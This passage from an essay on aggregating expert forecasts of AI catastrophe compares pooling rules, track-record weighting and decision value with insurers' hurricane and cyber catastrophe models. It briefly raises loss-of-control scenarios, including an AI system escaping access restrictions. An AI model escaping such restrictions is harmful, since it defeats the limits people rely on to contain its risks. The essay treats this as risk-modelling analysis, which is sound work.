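| Change to the three estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Middle rises from 1% to 5% | 8.4% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Highest rises from 20% to 40% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 1% |

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the arithmetic mean is the right rule if one source is roughly correct and nobody knows which. The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but makes the answer for one event depend on whether anyone asked about the others. Expected losses are also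 proportional to probabilities, so the difference between 1% and 3% matters far more to a decision than the difference between 0.01% and 0.0000001%.

The main argument for the geometric mean is that a very low estimate may contain information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes this point about logarithmic pooling, which for a yes-or-no question is the same as the geometric mean of odds. An expert who says 0.001% instead of 0.1% is making a much stronger claim, but the difference barely changes the arithmetic mean.

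Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, link each pooling rule to a way of scoring forecasts. The arithmetic mean goes with the quadratic score, which treats 1% and 0.1% as nearly the same forecast, while logarithmic pooling goes with the logarithmic score, which treats them as very different. Unlike the arithmetic mean, logarithmic pooling is also externally Bayesian, meaning that if all the experts receive the same new evidence, updating their forecasts before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled forecast. In the paper's example, three weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane hits Miami. The arithmetic mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds is 31%, so the choice of rule makes little difference there, but it changes the answer for the three AI estimates by a factor of five.

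Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* note that the geometric mean and the median have consistently beaten the arithmetic mean on ordinary questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The margin is small, however, and those questions are a poor test of probabilities like one in a thousand.

One commenter offers a counterexample to using the arithmetic mean. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100, which is far too high. Another commenter replies with an example that has the same numbers, in which ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. A formula that uses only the ten numbers must give the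 same answer in both cases, even though the tenth person is wrong about the lottery and right about the virus.

The choice of averaging rule has already changed a headline estimate of AI risk. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* combined ranges of expert opinion about the steps to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and reported a risk of about 1.6%, using the geometric mean of odds. It also gives a 33.2% chance that the true risk is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%. The 7.6% chance alone makes the arithmetic mean at least 2.7% (7.6% × 35%), and the full calculation gives 9.7%. If the distribution describes someone's beliefs, their probability of catastrophe is 9.7%. Bates makes a better point in warning that any mean is misleading here and that readers should see the whole distribution.

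The arithmetic mean seems the better default for combining estimates of AI catastrophe, because the sources disagree about how the world works, much as two catastrophe model vendors do, and at most one of them can be right. The case for the geometric mean is stronger within a panel whose members share a view of the problem but have seen different evidence. An analyst who reports one mean should also report the other.

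### Weights from a track record

Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy instead of equally would barely move the pooled estimate, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on these questions. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

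The AI questions look different on their own. Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

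The first three are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved quickly. Counting them as one result with the average probabilities, 9.7% and 24.6%, gives the experts 72% of the weight. If the four were independent evidence, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the other group's, and the experts would get 98%.

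The table applies these weights to the two groups' medians for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, which were 2.13% and 12%:

| Weight on experts | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1% |
| 72% | 9.2% |
| 98% | 11.8% |

Even the most extreme weights raise the estimate by less than a factor of two. The weighting also depends on the assumption that people who predict AI progress well can predict its dangers, but someone could easily predict progress correctly and still misjudge the dangers.

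The test has the same weakness as checking a hurricane model against small storms. Many of the resolved questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumes nothing changes or one that extends the current trend, and neither rule is much use for predicting an unprecedented event. The results do support pooling forecasts in general, because the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

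### Spread within and between sources

Blending also requires the analyst to separate the uncertainty within each source from the disagreement between sources. Suppose each figure from Sources A, B and C for the deaths of a tenth of humanity could, by the source's own assessment, be off by a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, the variance within the sources is 0.09 and the variance between their estimates is 0.89. Disagreement between the sources therefore accounts for about 91% of the total, so finding out why A and C differ would be much more useful than helping each source refine its own number.

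Real panels can show the opposite pattern, as in the 2022 tournament, where individual estimates of extinction risk varied far more than the two groups' medians. A chart with only the two medians would leave out most of this disagreement, so it would be better to plot each panel's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles side by side, as an insurer might plot each vendor's curve and band.

A confidence interval around a survey's median measures only sampling error. It shrinks as more people answer, even if none of them knows anything new, just as the simulation error in a catastrophe model shrinks with more simulations. An interval of 9% to 11% around a median of 10% would not show that researchers agree.

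### Deciding with a pooled estimate

Suppose a government can spend 5 units on a safeguard that would prevent a catastrophe with a loss of 100 units. At the pooled risk of 7.0%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 7 units, so it is worth buying and has an expected net gain of 2 units.

Someone who saw only the pooled estimate of 7.0% would have no reason to commission a study of whether A, B or C was right. The study would be pointless if all three estimates were 7.0%, but it is valuable when they are 0.1%, 1% and 20%. If the study settled the question, the government would buy the safeguard only if C was right, for an expected gain of 5 units (a one-in-three chance of gaining 15). Buying the safeguard straight away has an expected net gain of 2 units, so the study is worth up to 3 units.

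The pooling rule can also decide whether a risk passes a limit. If the limit were 2%, the risk would fail under the arithmetic mean but pass under the geometric mean of odds or the median. An alpha-maxmin rule with α = 0.5 would give Source B no weight and produce 10%. A regulator who picks the rule for its result is like an insurer that shops for a model. As with an insurer's capital, it seems best to pool first and then add any extra caution as a separate, stated amount.

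### Cyber catastrophe models

Insurers already use cyber catastrophe models, which simulate an attack or failure that hits many companies at once, such as a long outage at a cloud provider. Cyber risk resembles AI risk in that past losses are scarce and attackers adapt, but cyber models, like hurricane models, cover a defined portfolio and estimate losses in dollars.

Vendors' estimates of cyber losses differ widely. In 2023, Guy Carpenter ran models from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS, and their estimates of a 1-in-200 global loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion (Singh, 2024). Estimates of a 1-in-50 loss varied fivefold, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023). For comparison, three vendors' central estimates of a 1-in-250 hurricane loss in Florida differed by 17%.

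The vendors disagreed partly because they measured different things. ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* explains that CyberCube counted financial fraud as a large part of the cost of data theft and assumed that ransomware would reach more companies. For a cloud outage, all three vendors estimated different average losses per company. Guy Carpenter's *Under the Lens* (2023) found the largest differences for firms with revenue below $5 million.

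More data helped reduce the disagreement between models but did not remove it. The 2023 range for extreme events was narrower than in the broker's previous comparison. All three vendors then updated their models, and *Refocusing the Lens* (Fung, Iida and colleagues, 2024) found that the earlier conclusions generally still held, with company revenue still the main driver of the differences. Modelled losses also depend on the quality of the portfolio data. The cyber insurer Coalition describes tests of five models by the broker Gallagher Re, in which changes to the data, such as leaving out a company's industry, moved some models' losses by −55% to +35%.

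Insurers sell cyber cover despite all this because they can limit their losses from a mistake by capping each policy, excluding some events and repricing every year. Their experience is therefore encouraging for building models with little data, but less encouraging for relying on those models when nobody can cap the loss.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most common objection is that AI has no loss history. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that nobody can show a model is valid without outcomes to check it against, yet the model's purpose is to avoid those outcomes. The best reply is that insurers can't check the tail of their curves either, so they test parts of the model instead. The paper suggests doing the same for AI, for example by comparing a model's assumptions with trials that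 measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. This only partly answers the objection, because a hurricane model has at least had to match ordinary losses, while an AI risk model may never have faced a comparable test.

AI modellers also lack an agreed list of events. Cyber modellers can start from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control. Since modellers cover only the scenarios they select, their total may be a lower bound. Insurers have the same problem on a smaller scale, as the Tohoku earthquake showed. An AI modeller can likewise add a branch for "something else", but its probability is a guess, as it is in the formula for flawed arguments.

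Splitting a scenario into steps doesn't avoid the problem, because the steps may fail together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, warns of the philosophical limitations of "linear" models of AI risk. If catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail and each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is about 6% when the failures are independent and 50% when a single cause makes all four fail together.

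Forecasters also read one another, which reduces the effective number of sources. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts both start at 50% and move to 25% after seeing independent evidence. Someone who combines their evidence should move to 10%, but if both experts had read the same report, the answer would be 25%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) concludes more generally that the more information forecasters share, the less anyone should push a pooled forecast towards 0% or 100%. A partial remedy is to collect estimates before any discussion, as the 2022 tournament did, and to ask people what they based them on. This won't remove the influence of what they had all read beforehand. Language models that stand in for experts have the same problem, and Jackson and colleagues add that it is circular to use AI systems to judge the risk from AI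 systems.

Unlike hurricanes, governments and AI companies might respond to forecasts, so a frightening estimate could lead to rules that make it wrong. AI capabilities also change much faster than the climate, and Jackson and colleagues say most current risk models are snapshots that assume a fixed attacker and defender. The answer is to use short deadlines, ask for the risk with and without a given policy, and revise an estimate when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system. Insurers do something similar when they renew contracts every year. But later revisions don't help with a decision that can't wait for them.

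Nobody can learn from extinction, and this is the hardest difference from insurance to overcome. An insurer hit by an unexpected loss changes its model, and if it goes bankrupt, its competitors learn from it. In the invented curves, if 2050 arrived without extinction, Source C's weight would fall only from 33% to 31%. Whether a smaller disaster happens is much more informative. If AI caused a disaster with a million deaths, C's weight would rise to 80%, and if it didn't, C's weight would fall to 24%. This is a strong reason to ask for a curve, although it assumes that a source that is right about a million deaths is also right about extinction.

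The capital calculation doesn't apply to AI, because no reserve could pay for extinction. The closest insurance practice is an exposure limit, which for AI would mean restricting what a system can do or access. Unlike a policy cap, this limit would fail if the system escaped its restrictions.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Several researchers want to adapt methods for AI from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how component failures could combine into an accident and calculate the probability of each path. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and trace how each could lead to harm. They record their assumptions and place each risk in a broad band of likelihood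 and severity, such as an order of magnitude.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Jackson and colleagues agree that the classical method is a poor fit without major changes, because it assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail.

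Broad bands avoid false precision, but they can hide choices that matter. The two pooled estimates in the illustration, 1.3% and 7.0%, would both fall in a band from 1% to 10%, though only the first is below a 2% limit. Bands seem better suited to a first ranking of risks than to a decision near a threshold.

Jackson and colleagues compare two other approaches, SaferAI's set of cyber scenarios and a Bayesian network meant to show whether a system has crossed a risk threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked causes with a probability for each link. It can represent steps that depend on one another, but its basic form can't represent feedback, such as defenders responding to an attack. Larger networks also need many more estimates from experts.

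Workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the models and possibly averaging them, weighted by predictive skill, as some weather forecasters do. Weather forecasters can measure that skill every day, but AI modellers have no similar way to measure it for catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues also say that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions agree. That holds only if the models don't share mistakes, and models built from the same benchmarks and the same few experts probably would share them.

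Their more useful suggestion is to match the model to the decision. Two models' estimates of expected damage can differ by a factor of ten, but if both show the same safeguard reducing it most, that is enough to decide where to spend money first. Setting a limit on acceptable risk is much more demanding, and they suggest using cautious, upper-bound estimates for it. They also suggest that organisations that audit a developer's risk model should not sell that developer other services. Texas applies a similar rule to TWIA's brokers.
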